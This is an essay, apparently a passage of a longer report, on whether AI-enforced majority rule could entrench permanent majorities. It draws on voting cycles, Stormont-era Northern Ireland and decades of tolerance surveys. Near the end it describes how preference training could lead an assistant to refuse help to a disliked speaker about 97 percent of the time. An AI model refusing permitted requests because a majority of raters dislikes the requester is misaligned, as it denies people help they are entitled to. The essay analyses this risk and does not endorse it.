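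They then estimated that, with three possible answers, about 6 percent of all possible mixes of opinion produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 100 percent, provided that raters' rankings are partly random and no answer is favoured beyond a fixed limit. A chatbot can answer an open question in thousands of ways. But Barbaro and Kurella found that political preferences are far from random, so cycles may be much rarer on political questions. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if one good answer beats them all.

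Telling an AI to serve "the majority" therefore doesn't determine what it should say when majority preferences cycle among the best answers, and the result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues find that standard preference training, pushed to its limit, tends to settle on a single answer whether or not a majority prefers it to all the others. They favour Nash learning, in which two models compete to produce the answer that raters prefer. When preferences cycle so that no answer beats all the rest, Nash learning produces a mixture of at least three answers, so some minority preferences survive. But when one answer does beat all the rest, even by 51 percent to 49, the fully trained model gives that answer every time.

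The result also depends on which answers the developer shows raters. In the earlier example of 100 raters, answer A beats answer B by 55 to 45 if raters see only those two. If they also see C, which nobody ranks first, B wins under the Borda count, which standard training approximates. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness: adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. A developer can thus change the "majority" result without changing anyone's opinion, much as the neighbours could by reordering their votes.

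### Would a temporary majority freeze its win?

Miller argues that losers stay loyal because they may win later. But the winners may lose later, and the more certain they are of that, the more they gain by making their majority permanent. Suppose the three divisions of the 100 units take turns and last equally long. The farmers would then average about 37 units and the miners 30, so a law that fixed the split at 50 each would leave both better off for good.

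The fishers can respond by offering the farmers a permanent 60–40 split instead, and the miners can answer with an offer to the fishers. Coalitions cycle over what to freeze just as they cycle over how to divide the money. But this cycle ends the first time a coalition passes a law that nobody can reopen, whereas in ordinary politics the losers have many chances to recover.

Dahl saw the difficulty and replied in a later book, *Democracy and Its Critics*, that a majority acts undemocratically when it changes the rules to entrench itself. Democracy Paradox calls this answer unsatisfying. The definition is sound, but it gives the farmers and miners no reason to hold back.

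The risk of failure is a stronger reason to hold back. Suppose that after a failed freeze, the fishers would win the next vote and take revenge, leaving the farmers and miners with nothing. The farmers would then need at least a 73 percent chance of success to prefer the attempt to their average of 37 units, and the miners would need at least 60 percent. Reliable AI enforcement would make the attempt more attractive by raising the odds that a freeze holds.

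The farmers and miners could freeze the split without force by requiring more than two-thirds of the vote for any change, since they would never vote to give up their 50 units. Miller (2014) states the general principle that the larger the majority a rule requires, the more outcomes become impossible to overturn. Ruling coalitions can therefore use such rules to protect themselves, though constitutions also use them to protect minorities. If the three groups had adopted the two-thirds rule when each had a third of the money, it would have protected all of them.

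Fidesz's changes to Hungary's constitution only partly locked in its majority, because its opponents could still stand for election and its supporters could still desert it.

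## Why do some majorities last?

Péter Magyar could take voters from Fidesz because people choose their party, but a majority fixed by religion is much harder to break up. The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland from 1921 until 1972 without ever being voted out, which makes it one of the hardest cases for the view that coalitions always shift.

### Cross-cutting and reinforcing divisions

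Political scientists call the kind of divisions Miller valued "cross-cutting". They call divisions "reinforcing" when the same line separates people by religion, class and party.

Suppose a town has 100 voters. Sixty belong to the larger church and 40 to the smaller one, and 60 own their homes while 40 rent. The town votes on which church will run the school, then on whether owners or renters will pay for a new road. If everyone backs their own side, the larger church and the owners each win 60 to 40.

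| Result for the voter | Cross-cutting: 60 percent of each church's members own homes | Reinforcing: the larger church's members own all the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Wins both votes | 36 | 60 |
| Wins one vote | 48 | 0 |
| Loses both votes | 16 | 40 |

A third division of the same size, unrelated to the first two, would cut the group that always loses to about 6 voters. If every division followed the same line, that group would stay at 40 however many issues came up. Politicians would also behave differently in the two towns. A homeowners' candidate who insulted the smaller church would risk losing 24 of his 60 supporters in the cross-cutting town and none in the reinforcing one.

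In Mali, ethnic identity is a poor predictor of how people vote, and parties do not form along ethnic lines. Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, used an experiment to find out why, and they credit part of the effect to cousinage, an informal institution that gives people ties across ethnic groups. But Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, argue from survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan that cross-cutting divisions alone do not produce cooperation, and that much depends on exactly how the divisions overlap. How much people care about each division probably matters too. If the school matters far more to everyone than the road, the renters in the larger church have little reason to change sides.

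### Northern Ireland, 1921 to 1972

When Britain partitioned Ireland, it gave six northern counties their own parliament, usually called Stormont after its later site. About two-thirds of the people were Protestants, most of them unionists who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The rest were mainly Catholics, most of them nationalists who wanted a united Ireland. The two groups also differed partly by class. Whyte (1983), in *How much discrimination was there under the unionist regime, 1921-68?*, cites census evidence that Protestants held more than their share of professional, managerial and skilled jobs, while Catholics were more often unskilled or unemployed.

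According to ARK, a Northern Irish research archive, the Unionist Party won between 32 and 40 of the 52 seats in each of Stormont's 12 general elections. The results of six of these elections follow.

| Election | Unionist Party | Independent unionists | Nationalists and republicans | Labour, Liberals and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1925 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1929 | 37 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
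| 1945 | 33 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 1958 | 36 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 1965 | 36 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

In 1933 only 19 seats were contested. But the party did have majority support. In elections to the UK parliament, it won 64.9 percent of the Northern Irish vote in 1935, according to ARK, and 62.8 percent in 1950, according to ARK's *The 1950 Westminster Elections in Northern Ireland*.

The government still changed the voting rules to protect itself, and the change hurt rivals within its own community most. Stormont's first two elections used proportional representation, and in 1925 Labour, independent unionists and other small groups won eight seats. The government switched to single-member districts for the 1929 election. Whyte reports that the small groups fell to four seats, although their share of the vote rose, while the nationalists lost only one. A Protestant shipyard worker who cared about wages now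 had less reason to vote for a party that appealed to both Protestants and Catholics. Labour recovered a little, winning four seats in 1958 and again in 1962, but never came close to governing.

The Unionists created majorities in local government that they did not have among the voters. They had reason to fear nationalist control. The Irish Story's *Revisiting the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Movement* recounts that nationalists won Derry city and the county councils of Fermanagh and Tyrone in 1920, and that these councils still gave their allegiance to the new Irish government in Dublin in mid-1922. The Northern Ireland government abolished proportional representation for local elections in 1922 and redrew many boundaries the next year. Whyte counts 13 councils that nationalists had controlled under the old system and Unionists later captured.

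Derry, officially Londonderry, was the most glaring case. In its 1969 report, available in the conflict archive CAIN, an official commission under Lord Cameron described the city's wards as they stood in 1967.

| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Council seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 Unionist |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 Unionist |
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-Unionist |
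| Whole city | 14,429 | 8,781 | 12 Unionist, 8 non-Unionist |

Catholics made up 62 percent of the voters, but 70 percent of them lived in the South Ward, so they elected only 40 percent of the council. The council's housing policy maintained this imbalance by rehousing Catholics almost exclusively in the South Ward. The commission observed that control of these councils never swung between parties as it did between Conservatives and Labour in Britain, and that the original choice of wards had settled the result permanently.

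Jobs followed a similar pattern. In 1951 nationalists held just over 40 percent of local authorities' manual jobs but 11.8 percent of the senior posts. Whyte considers other explanations, including Catholics' lower average schooling and the reluctance of some to serve a state they rejected, and concludes that discrimination also contributed. But he finds little evidence that the government rigged the Stormont districts against nationalists overall, and he dismisses some of their wilder claims.

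### How Unionist rule ended

Because the minority could not win an election, it held protest marches from 1968. The civil rights movement demanded fair housing, fair ward boundaries and "one man, one vote". The last demand arose because more than a quarter of Stormont's electors could not vote in local elections. The government gave way on much of this, replacing Derry's council with an appointed commission, promising every adult a local vote and agreeing to let an independent body draw the wards.

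These concessions split the Unionist party at the 1969 Stormont election, and Terence O'Neill, the reforming prime minister, resigned soon afterwards, according to RTÉ's *Cameron Report*. Even so, the party won 54.3 percent of the vote and 8 of Northern Ireland's 12 Westminster seats in June 1970, by CAIN's figures. As violence grew, the British government suspended Stormont in March 1972 and took over the region's government.

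The Unionists lost power without losing their majority. Their opponents could still organise, and the government in London had the authority to overrule the Unionists. One-party rule in the American South ended in a similar way. Democrats governed most Southern states for generations while law and violence kept most black citizens from voting, until the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965 forced the states to let them vote. A majority that controls a sovereign state has no government above it, so these two cases offer little reassurance about a national majority of the same kind.

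### What is wrong with always losing?

Northern Ireland is easy to condemn because of the discrimination there. A persistent minority whose rights the majority respects is a harder case. Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that such a minority still has a serious complaint, and that its existence weakens a democracy's authority.

In Christiano's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well but follow its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never shares. Indigenous peoples in developed countries have often been in this position. Everyone has an interest in correcting other people's biases and in shaping a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never wins can do neither. Christiano argues that people should obey democratic decisions because an equal vote publicly treats them as equals.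 When the same people lose every time, society publicly treats them as inferiors, and that reason for obeying loses its force.

AI could wrong a minority by default, without any censorship. For example, a company might train its assistant to be considerate toward a religious minority, but use most raters' idea of what is considerate. The believers would get polite answers that never made sense to them, and they could not outvote the raters.

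Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, describes the wrong done to a persistent minority as a lack of power. To test his view, Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. No single vote ever changes the result, so by one standard measure no voter, black or white, has any power. On that measure, the black voters are unlucky but no less powerful than the white voters. Abizadeh replies that people gain power when many others are disposed to act with them toward the same ends, which he calls the power of numbers.

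Ingham and Kolodny doubt that this helps. If one white voter turned against white supremacy, the other two million would still vote for it, and he would lose just as a black voter does. He would win only if whatever changed his mind had also changed theirs. They compare the white voter to a man who prays for rain only on days when rain is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. They accept that the black voters have a complaint, and mention other possible grounds for it, including the oppressive policies themselves and the fact that black voters as a group never decide anything.

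Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, has since defended a broader idea of power. A mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes, for example, is powerful even when he does nothing. It is less clear that an ordinary member of a majority resembles the godfather, because his fellow voters pursue their own wishes and would ignore a change in his.

The disagreement affects the remedy. If the wrong is unequal power, equality may sometimes require unequal rules, and Abizadeh defends federalism on this ground. A minority concentrated in one region could govern itself there. But Protestants were a minority in Ireland as a whole, and giving them a region of their own made Catholics a persistent minority inside it. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) accepts limits on majorities that protect rights, but warns that extreme over-representation of small regions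 and excessive judicial vetoes let partisan minorities rule.

### Guinier's remedies

Lani Guinier, an American law professor, looked for ways to help minorities without drawing a separate district for each. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, she proposes cumulative voting, which gives each voter as many votes as there are seats and lets them put several on one candidate.

Suppose 1,000 voters, each with five votes, elect a council of five, and 800 of them belong to a majority that always votes together. If a voter can give each candidate only one vote, the majority's five candidates get 800 votes each, the minority's get 200, and the majority takes every seat. Under cumulative voting, the 200 minority voters can each give all five votes to one candidate, who gets 1,000. The majority has 4,000 votes to spread over five candidates, or 800 each, so it can't keep the minority's candidate out.

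Guinier likes the method because voters decide at each election which group they belong to. A scattered minority can use it, and so can tenants or environmentalists, which might encourage alliances across racial lines. One US school board adopted it in 1999 to settle a lawsuit. A black candidate and a Latino candidate won seats, and turnout tripled, according to The Public i, a community newspaper. This is only one favourable example, and the system's novelty may explain some of the turnout.

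A council member who loses every vote four to one is still in a persistent minority, as the nationalists at Stormont were with their dozen seats. Guinier's broader principle is that groups should take turns, so that a minority sometimes gets its way. According to Christian Science Monitor's *Lani Guinier States Her Case* (1994), many details of her remedies remained unclear. The article also reported that some critics believed she underestimated how far integration would eventually give minorities their share of power.

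### Permanent majorities that never arrived

American forecasters have repeatedly predicted lasting majorities that then fell apart. In *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002), John Judis and Ruy Teixeira predicted that growing numbers of professionals, working women and ethnic minorities would make the Democrats the majority party by the end of the decade. Two years later George W. Bush won re-election with 50.7 percent of the vote, and his strategist Karl Rove hoped for a durable Republican majority. The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008.

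From 2007 to 2024, neither party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for more than two years at a time. Barack Obama won 52.9 percent of the popular vote in 2008, which seemed to prove Judis and Teixeira right, but the Republicans gained 63 House seats in 2010. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, lost it in 2020 and won it again in 2024, when he did better among Hispanic voters than he had before.

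The population trends behind the Democratic forecast were real, but the groups' growth was steadier than their party loyalty. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of voters and splits 70 to 30 for one party, which adds 4 points to that party's margin. If the group grows to 15 percent of voters but splits 60 to 40, it adds only 3 points. White voters without degrees also moved toward the Republicans, and Judis and Teixeira had said that Democrats would need to keep a good share of them.

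These failures show that a lead of a few points is a poor guide to the next decade. They don't show that every majority is fragile, because the two American parties are closely matched and each can gain by courting the other's voters. In Northern Ireland in 1935, by contrast, the Unionists led the nationalists by more than 40 points, and almost no Catholics were open to voting Unionist.

### Which divisions could supply a stable majority?

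The Northern Irish majority resembled, in several ways, the kind that permanent AI-backed rule would require. People were born into it, it was well over half the electorate, class partly reinforced religion, and the question of which state to belong to outweighed everything else. In a country with a division like that, the first assumption in the argument for permanent majority rule is quite plausible. That assumption is much less plausible for a majority united only by opinion. A 55 percent coalition is also easier to break than a 65 percent one, since it can lose its majority by offending one supporter in ten.

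AI policy itself does not seem to create such a division, at least in the United States. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Party leaders could still turn AI into a partisan issue, as they have done with other subjects. Some questions about AI, such as what a school's AI tutor should teach about religion or national history, would probably divide people along existing lines from the start.

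However, the fear does not depend on people disagreeing about AI. In Derry, the majority on the council used housing to protect itself, although housing was not what divided the city. A majority like the Unionists could use AI in the same way, to sort applicants for homes and jobs or to draw wards. Officials at the Ministry of Home Affairs drew Derry's new wards in 1936, and Whyte reports that they did this better than the local Unionists had.

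## Do majorities protect people they dislike?

The Unionists who ran Derry used their power against people they distrusted. The enforcement version of the fear assumes that a majority would go further and silence its opponents. Sceptics reply that most members of a majority value tolerance.

American researchers have surveyed the public about tolerance since the 1950s. Nearly everyone in these surveys supports rights such as free speech in general (abstract tolerance), but often only a minority has supported the same rights for a named, disliked group (concrete tolerance).

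### Stouffer's survey of 1954

The sociologist Samuel Stouffer organised a national study in the summer of 1954, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists in government was at its height. He published the results the next year as *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*. According to Blum and Kalven's *The Art of Opinion Research* (1956), interviewers spoke to about 5,000 members of the public and 1,500 community leaders. Two polling agencies each questioned half the sample, and their results matched closely.

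The interviewers described a person with unpopular views and asked whether the respondent would let him make a speech in their community, keep his book in the public library, and let him teach in a college. *Trends in Support for Civil Liberties* (Smith 2011) reports that for someone who opposed all churches and religion, 37 percent would have allowed the speech, 35 percent the book and 12 percent the teaching job. For an admitted Communist, the figures were 27, 27 and 6 percent. Even for a socialist, 31 percent would have refused the speech.

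Stouffer nevertheless expected tolerance to spread, because community leaders were more tolerant than the public, and tolerance was higher among younger and better-educated people. He had read many of the questionnaires and thought that most people who gave intolerant answers were decent citizens. Few of them were agitated about the subject. Fewer than 1 percent of respondents mentioned Communism or civil liberties when interviewers asked what worried them, and 30 percent could not name any member of Congress who was investigating Communists.

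The law professors Blum and Kalven pointed out that a respondent in Stouffer's survey who would not "allow" a speech might have meant that he would not invite the speaker, that he would try to stop the meeting, or that he wanted officials to stop it whether or not the law let them. The survey also counted every answer equally, however weakly the person held it. The percentages therefore show how many people were willing to deny a right when asked, but they are weak evidence of how many would have taken any trouble to do so.

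### Agreement on principles, division on cases

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg examined whether people who accept democratic principles also accept what follows from them. They interviewed a random 1 percent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They chose registered voters in educated towns because they thought agreement was most likely to appear there.

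They read out five general statements, including "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions." Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent of respondents agreed with each. They then read ten statements that applied the principles to particular cases. For each of the ten, fewer than 90 percent gave the answer that the principles required.

| Where most voters gave an answer that broke the principles | Specific statements |
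|---|---|
| Both towns | Only taxpayers should vote in referendums on tax-supported projects; a Communist should not run for mayor; the people should keep an elected Communist mayor out of office; a doctors' association has no right to organise its members to vote as a bloc |
| Tallahassee only | Only well-informed people should vote in city referendums; a Communist should not make a speech favouring Communism |
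| Neither town | A speaker should not attack churches and religion; a speaker should not call for government ownership of big industries; a black citizen should not run for mayor; white people should keep an elected black mayor out of office |

Many people must have held both the principle that every citizen should have an equal say and a view that contradicts it. Among highly educated people in Ann Arbor, 75.8 percent would have let only taxpayers vote on tax-supported projects. If this group endorsed the principle at the same rate as everyone else, at least 70 percent of the group held both views.

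Not all of these answers showed intolerance. Someone can want only taxpayers to vote on taxes without disliking anybody, and Prothro and Grigg granted that people could defend such views on other grounds. The answers about Communists are better evidence that people fail to apply tolerance in specific cases. Prothro and Grigg thought people who would deny a Communist the right to speak were reacting against Communism rather than free speech, since they had just endorsed free speech.

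McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, used 1950s surveys of several thousand people to compare politically active Americans with the general public. According to *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, a set of lecture slides, both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles. Politically active people also widely accepted the procedural rules of democracy, but the general public did not reach 75 percent agreement on them. Critics of both studies include Femia (1979), who questioned their theory and data in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*.

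### Did tolerance rise after the 1950s?

The General Social Survey, a regular national survey of American adults, has included Stouffer's questions since the 1970s, with new speakers added. Smith's figures for the percentage who would let each person speak in their community suggest a large improvement.

| Speaker | 1954 | First year in the General Social Survey | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of all churches and religion | 37 | 66 (1972) | 76 |
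| Admitted Communist | 27 | 53 (1972) | 64 |
| Man who admits he is homosexual | – | 62 (1973) | 86 |
| Advocate of military rule | – | 55 (1976) | 69 |
| Person who believes black people are genetically inferior | – | 62 (1976) | 58 |
| Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States | – | 41 (2008) | 41 |

People can only tolerate something they object to. Most Americans who would let a gay man speak in 2010 did not object to him, so their answer is evidence that prejudice had faded, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a group they hated. Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979) that earlier researchers were wrong to choose the groups themselves. Communists, for example, frightened nearly everyone in 1954 but fewer people twenty years later.

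Their solution, which they developed further in *Political Tolerance and American Democracy* (1982), was to let each respondent choose the group. The interviewer shows a list of controversial groups from the left and the right and asks which one the respondent likes least. The remaining questions are about that group, such as whether its members should be allowed to hold a rally or teach in public schools, and whether the government should be allowed to tap their phones. A conservative might answer about Communists and a liberal about the Ku Klux Klan, but both are answering about a group they strongly dislike.

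With this method, most of the improvement disappeared. According to Sniderman's summary in *Political Realism* (2023), Americans in the 1970s were as intolerant of the groups they feared as those in the 1950s had been of Communists. Liberals had looked more tolerant than conservatives, but they were about as unwilling to protect the right-wing groups they disliked as conservatives were to protect left-wing ones.

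The method has its own weakness. One early list included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, both of which had recently engaged in violence, so a person who wanted the police to tap those groups' phones may have supported free speech but worried about bombs.

*Intolerance and political repression in the United States* (Gibson 2008) reports a 2005 survey that repeated some of Stouffer's questions. According to Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us?*, 68 percent of respondents would have refused a Communist permission to speak in 1954, and 54 percent in 2005. Gibson got much the same result when he asked about each respondent's least-liked group, so the intolerance was not simply a leftover fear of Communists.

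His 54 percent doesn't fit well with the General Social Survey, in which 68 percent of Americans would have allowed a Communist to speak in 2006. The gap is too wide to be chance and most likely comes from a difference in how the interviewers asked the question or recorded the answers. Comparing results over time within one survey is safer than relying on either survey's level. Both show more tolerance of Communists than in 1954, and the General Social Survey shows almost no change over 34 years in tolerance of a racist speaker, who offended more Americans as time passed. Tolerance in concrete cases seems to have grown mainly because people stopped objecting to particular groups.

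### Pluralistic intolerance

Sullivan and his colleagues argued that so much intolerance did so little damage because Americans in the 1970s disagreed about whom they disliked most. Dislikes were spread over so many groups that no majority formed against any one of them, a pattern the researchers called pluralistic intolerance.

Suppose 100 voters form five blocs of 20, and each bloc wants to ban a different group. If the other 80 voters vote against it, each ban loses 80 to 20, even if nobody believes in free speech.

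Majorities might not protect people they dislike, even when voters disagree about which group is worst. A survey that asks only for each voter's least-liked group doesn't record second and third choices. If 100 voters dislike the same five groups but split evenly over which is worst, only 20 will name any given group, but all 100 might vote to ban it. Voters can also trade support. Three of these blocs of 20 could back one law banning all three of their least-liked groups, and it would pass by 60 votes to 40 if each bloc cared more about its own ban than about the other two groups' rights. An opposition can defeat a majority government with the same kind of coalition of minorities.

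Scattered intolerance may also discourage speech even without a ban. Gibson found that in 1954, 84.7 percent of Americans said they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to, compared with 75.6 percent in 2005. About 40 percent of people who sympathised with atheists or gay rights activists felt that their freedom to speak was limited, compared with more than 60 percent of those who sympathised with American Communists, militarists or radical Muslims. People who felt less free were also more intolerant, though Gibson could only speculate about why.

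The protection disappears when people's dislikes converge on one group, as they did on Communists in 1954. More recently, Sniderman reports that large majorities of non-Muslims in Western Europe, often 75 percent or more, refuse to side with Muslims whose democratic rights are in question, for example over whether a Muslim group may rent a meeting room in a public library. By his account, people who simply hate Muslims are a minority in these liberal democracies. He thinks the majority forms when the meeting is about conservative religious teaching on women, because the audience hears the teaching as a call to act on it. Many people with liberal values then join those who would have opposed any Muslim meeting.

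Americans have also converged on which groups they dislike. Mutz (2023), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, used the least-liked method on a national panel four times between February 2020 and October 2022, with 2,601 to 4,124 respondents each time. Respondents chose from a list of nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups. The percentages below show their choices in October 2022, with "racists", white supremacists and the Ku Klux Klan counted together as racist groups.

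| Respondents | Chose a left-leaning group | Chose a right-leaning group | Chose a racist group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 72 | 50 |
| Democrats | 8 | 92 | 65 |
| Independents | 26 | 74 | 51 |
| Republicans | 59 | 41 | 30 |

Racist groups were the most common choice even among Republicans. Mutz also calculated how scattered each party's dislikes were. Her figures are equivalent to an even split among eight groups for Republicans and four for Democrats.

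People can name a group they dislike without wanting to silence it, and Mutz suspects that the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 led more people to name racists. Individual choices also changed over time. Only 44 percent of those who answered all four times named the same group each time, although 71 percent always chose from the same side of politics. Even so, half the country named one kind of group, which is far from the scattered dislike that Sullivan and his colleagues thought kept everyone safe.

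Mutz doesn't think the older pattern was safe either. She calls it "precisely the problem" when Democrats are intolerant of the right and Republicans are intolerant of the left, because no prominent politician is left to defend free speech for both sides. In a place like Northern Ireland, where divisions reinforce one another, the majority's dislikes would probably have converged already.

### Who became less tolerant

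Stouffer expected each generation to be more tolerant than its parents. Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022), in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States*, found that this held for most kinds of speech but reversed for racist speech. They combined the General Social Survey's questions on speeches, teaching and library books into a score from 0 (would allow none of them) to 1 (would allow all three). The scores for a speaker who believes black people are inferior changed as follows.

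| Group | 1976 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Liberals | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Conservatives | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| College graduates | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Others | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The average score for Communists and atheists rose from 0.55 to 0.73 over the same period. The groups that had been most willing to let a racist speak moved furthest, and two of the three old gaps closed or reversed.

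Chong and his colleagues attribute the change to arguments, which began in universities, that racist speech harms its targets and undermines equality. In older generations, people who favoured racial equality were if anything more willing than others to tolerate racist speech, but in younger generations they are less willing. The timing and the groups affected fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't observe people changing their minds after hearing the arguments.

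They also ran an experiment in 2021 in which randomly chosen groups of Americans judged different kinds of offensive material. Liberals scored 0.65 on tolerance of left-wing material, 0.65 on right-wing material that had nothing to do with minorities, and 0.44 on material that insulted minorities or women. Conservatives scored 0.46, 0.78 and 0.73 on the same three categories. In the 1970s, 56 percent of people thought a humour magazine that ridiculed black people, women or other minorities should be free to print what it wanted. By 2021 the figure was 37 percent, although the two surveys drew their samples differently.

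This unwillingness extends to fairly ordinary opinions. In polls of California voters in 2016 and 2020, researchers described a campus dispute over a visiting speaker and asked whether the university should let the event go ahead. One speaker held that women who accuse men of sexual harassment should not automatically be believed, and another that many Islamic beliefs conflict with democratic values. Only a little over half of voters supported letting the more moderate speakers appear, and support never rose above 61 percent. Some of the rest were unsure rather than in favor of canceling.

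Scholars dispute whether this counts as intolerance. Someone who would refuse a platform to a racist may be weighing free speech against equality, and many democracies do restrict such speech by law. If so, the respondent still holds the principle of free speech but makes a considered exception to it. Mutz's results count somewhat against this reading. Democrats in her panel were less tolerant than independents of every kind of group they disliked, racist or not, and she suspects that an exception made for one group spreads to others. But Republicans were also less tolerant than independents when they disliked a non-racist group. College graduates were more tolerant than others whichever kind of group they disliked, as Bobo and Licari (1989) had also found. Stouffer was therefore right about education, even if he was too hopeful about the young.

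### Do officials and courts do the protecting?

Survey answers may matter little if the public doesn't make the decisions. Many political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought that educated and politically active people protect unpopular minorities, while most other citizens are too uninterested in politics to act on their intolerance. Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, credits this theory's name to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset.

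There is good evidence that disliked groups are sometimes better protected than polls suggest. In Stouffer's survey, about twice as many community leaders as ordinary people would have let an atheist or a Communist speak, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community*. In Tallahassee, 42 percent of Prothro and Grigg's respondents said that a black citizen should not run for mayor, but a black candidate had campaigned for the job a few months earlier and white residents made no effort to stop him. The Supreme Court has consistently refused to exempt hate speech from constitutional protection, whatever the polls show. In 1978 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) went to court for neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. It won the case but lost many members and donors.

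But the people who are supposed to protect minorities have often led the attack on them. In *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare* (1988), Gibson compared the repressive laws that American states passed in that period with the opinions of leaders and ordinary people in each state. He concluded that leaders, not the public, seemed to be responsible. Leaders also differ widely in their tolerance, even though they are tolerant on average. Sniderman cites a study from around 1980 in which 87 percent of liberal community leaders scored high on support for civil liberties, against 35 percent of conservative ones. Lawyers in Stouffer's survey were harsher than the general public toward witnesses who refused to testify about their friends.

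Leaders' commitments also change. The ACLU defended white nationalists' right to rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. After the rally turned deadly, a leaked internal memo proposed that the organisation consider how speech might affect marginalised communities before taking such cases. Mutz adds that prominent politicians in both American parties have tried to censor views they oppose.

Prothro and Grigg had seen that the theory could work in either direction. They thought white voters in Tallahassee might have blocked the black candidate if local leaders had encouraged them to, as leaders in Little Rock had encouraged resistance to school desegregation. An indifferent public leaves the decision to its leaders, who may protect a minority or persecute it.

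The second assumption therefore requires only that the majority dislike the target enough not to object when officials act. The majority need not be eager to silence anyone, and in 1954 it plainly wasn't. Public apathy protects dissenters when repression depends on volunteers, such as neighbours who inform or crowds who break up meetings, but it protects them much less if software can replace informers.

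The surveys also give the assumption weaker support because nearly all of them ask about fringe groups. A majority that would ban a Klan rally might still be horrified by a ban on the main opposition party. A permanent majority would have to silence rivals who could win. To do that with public consent, a government would probably have to persuade people that the opposition belonged with the fringe, as McCarthy tried to do by linking his opponents to Communism.

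### Principles or cases as lessons for an AI

A developer who wants an AI system to reflect public opinion can ask people to approve general principles, which the developer then writes into the model's rules, or ask them to judge particular answers, as in preference training.

In 2010, 41 percent of Americans would have let the Muslim clergyman in the General Social Survey speak. If a company's raters felt the same way about an assistant helping him with a speech, 59 out of 100 would prefer a refusal, and preference training at a strength of 10 would make the assistant refuse about 97 percent of the time. If the company also asked these raters whether the minority should be free to seek support for its opinions, and they answered as the voters Prothro and Grigg surveyed did, about 95 percent would say yes. An assistant that applied this rule consistently would help the clergyman.

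Real raters might split differently, because people who would let a man speak may not want their assistant to write for him. A refusal would also matter far more if officials used the same model to grant permits, whether for his public meetings or for the couple who wanted to teach at home.

The case for following principles is that people endorse them without knowing who will benefit, which makes it harder to favour their own side. Prothro and Grigg also found that educated people were more likely to follow a principle through to its consequences, and took this as a sign that many others hadn't noticed them. An AI system could apply principles more consistently than its public does.

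However, people may agree to a principle so readily because it is vague, and their judgments on specific cases contain information it leaves out. Some speakers are inciting violence, which American law doesn't protect either. The liberals in Chong and colleagues' experiment knew what free speech meant and still made an exception for attacks on minorities. A developer who treats every such exception as a mistake is overruling the public in the name of the public's own principles, much as a judge does. That may be right, but it leaves the decision to a few people, and the elitist theory's record is no guarantee that they will protect minorities.

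Training on cases would also reproduce pluralistic intolerance in an exaggerated form. If 20 of 100 raters object to helping each of five groups, the majority favors helping every time, and strong training makes the assistant help all five almost without exception. If 60 object to helping one particular group, strong training makes the assistant refuse that group almost as reliably. Groups that only a minority dislikes would be safer with this assistant than with the raters themselves, and a group that most people dislike would be worse off.

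When a company collects the judgments also matters. In 1954, only 12 percent of Americans would have let an opponent of religion teach in a college, so an assistant trained on their judgments would have learned that such people should not teach there. By 2010, 60 percent would have allowed it. Written principles might have held up better, though in 1954 the people writing them could easily have added an exception for atheists. A developer who keeps collecting new judgments will eventually pick up a change like this one, provided people can still hear the arguments that would change their minds.

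## What do members of the public ask for when they help write rules for AI?

Since 2023, several companies and research groups have asked members of the public to help write rules for AI. Participants mostly asked for honest, balanced and respectful assistants. This looks like good evidence that a majority would not turn AI against everyone else, though the organisers also influenced the results by choosing the wording, removing many proposals and deciding how much agreement a rule needed.

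### The 2023 experiment

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on, and lets them add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis identified two opinion groups from the pattern of votes.

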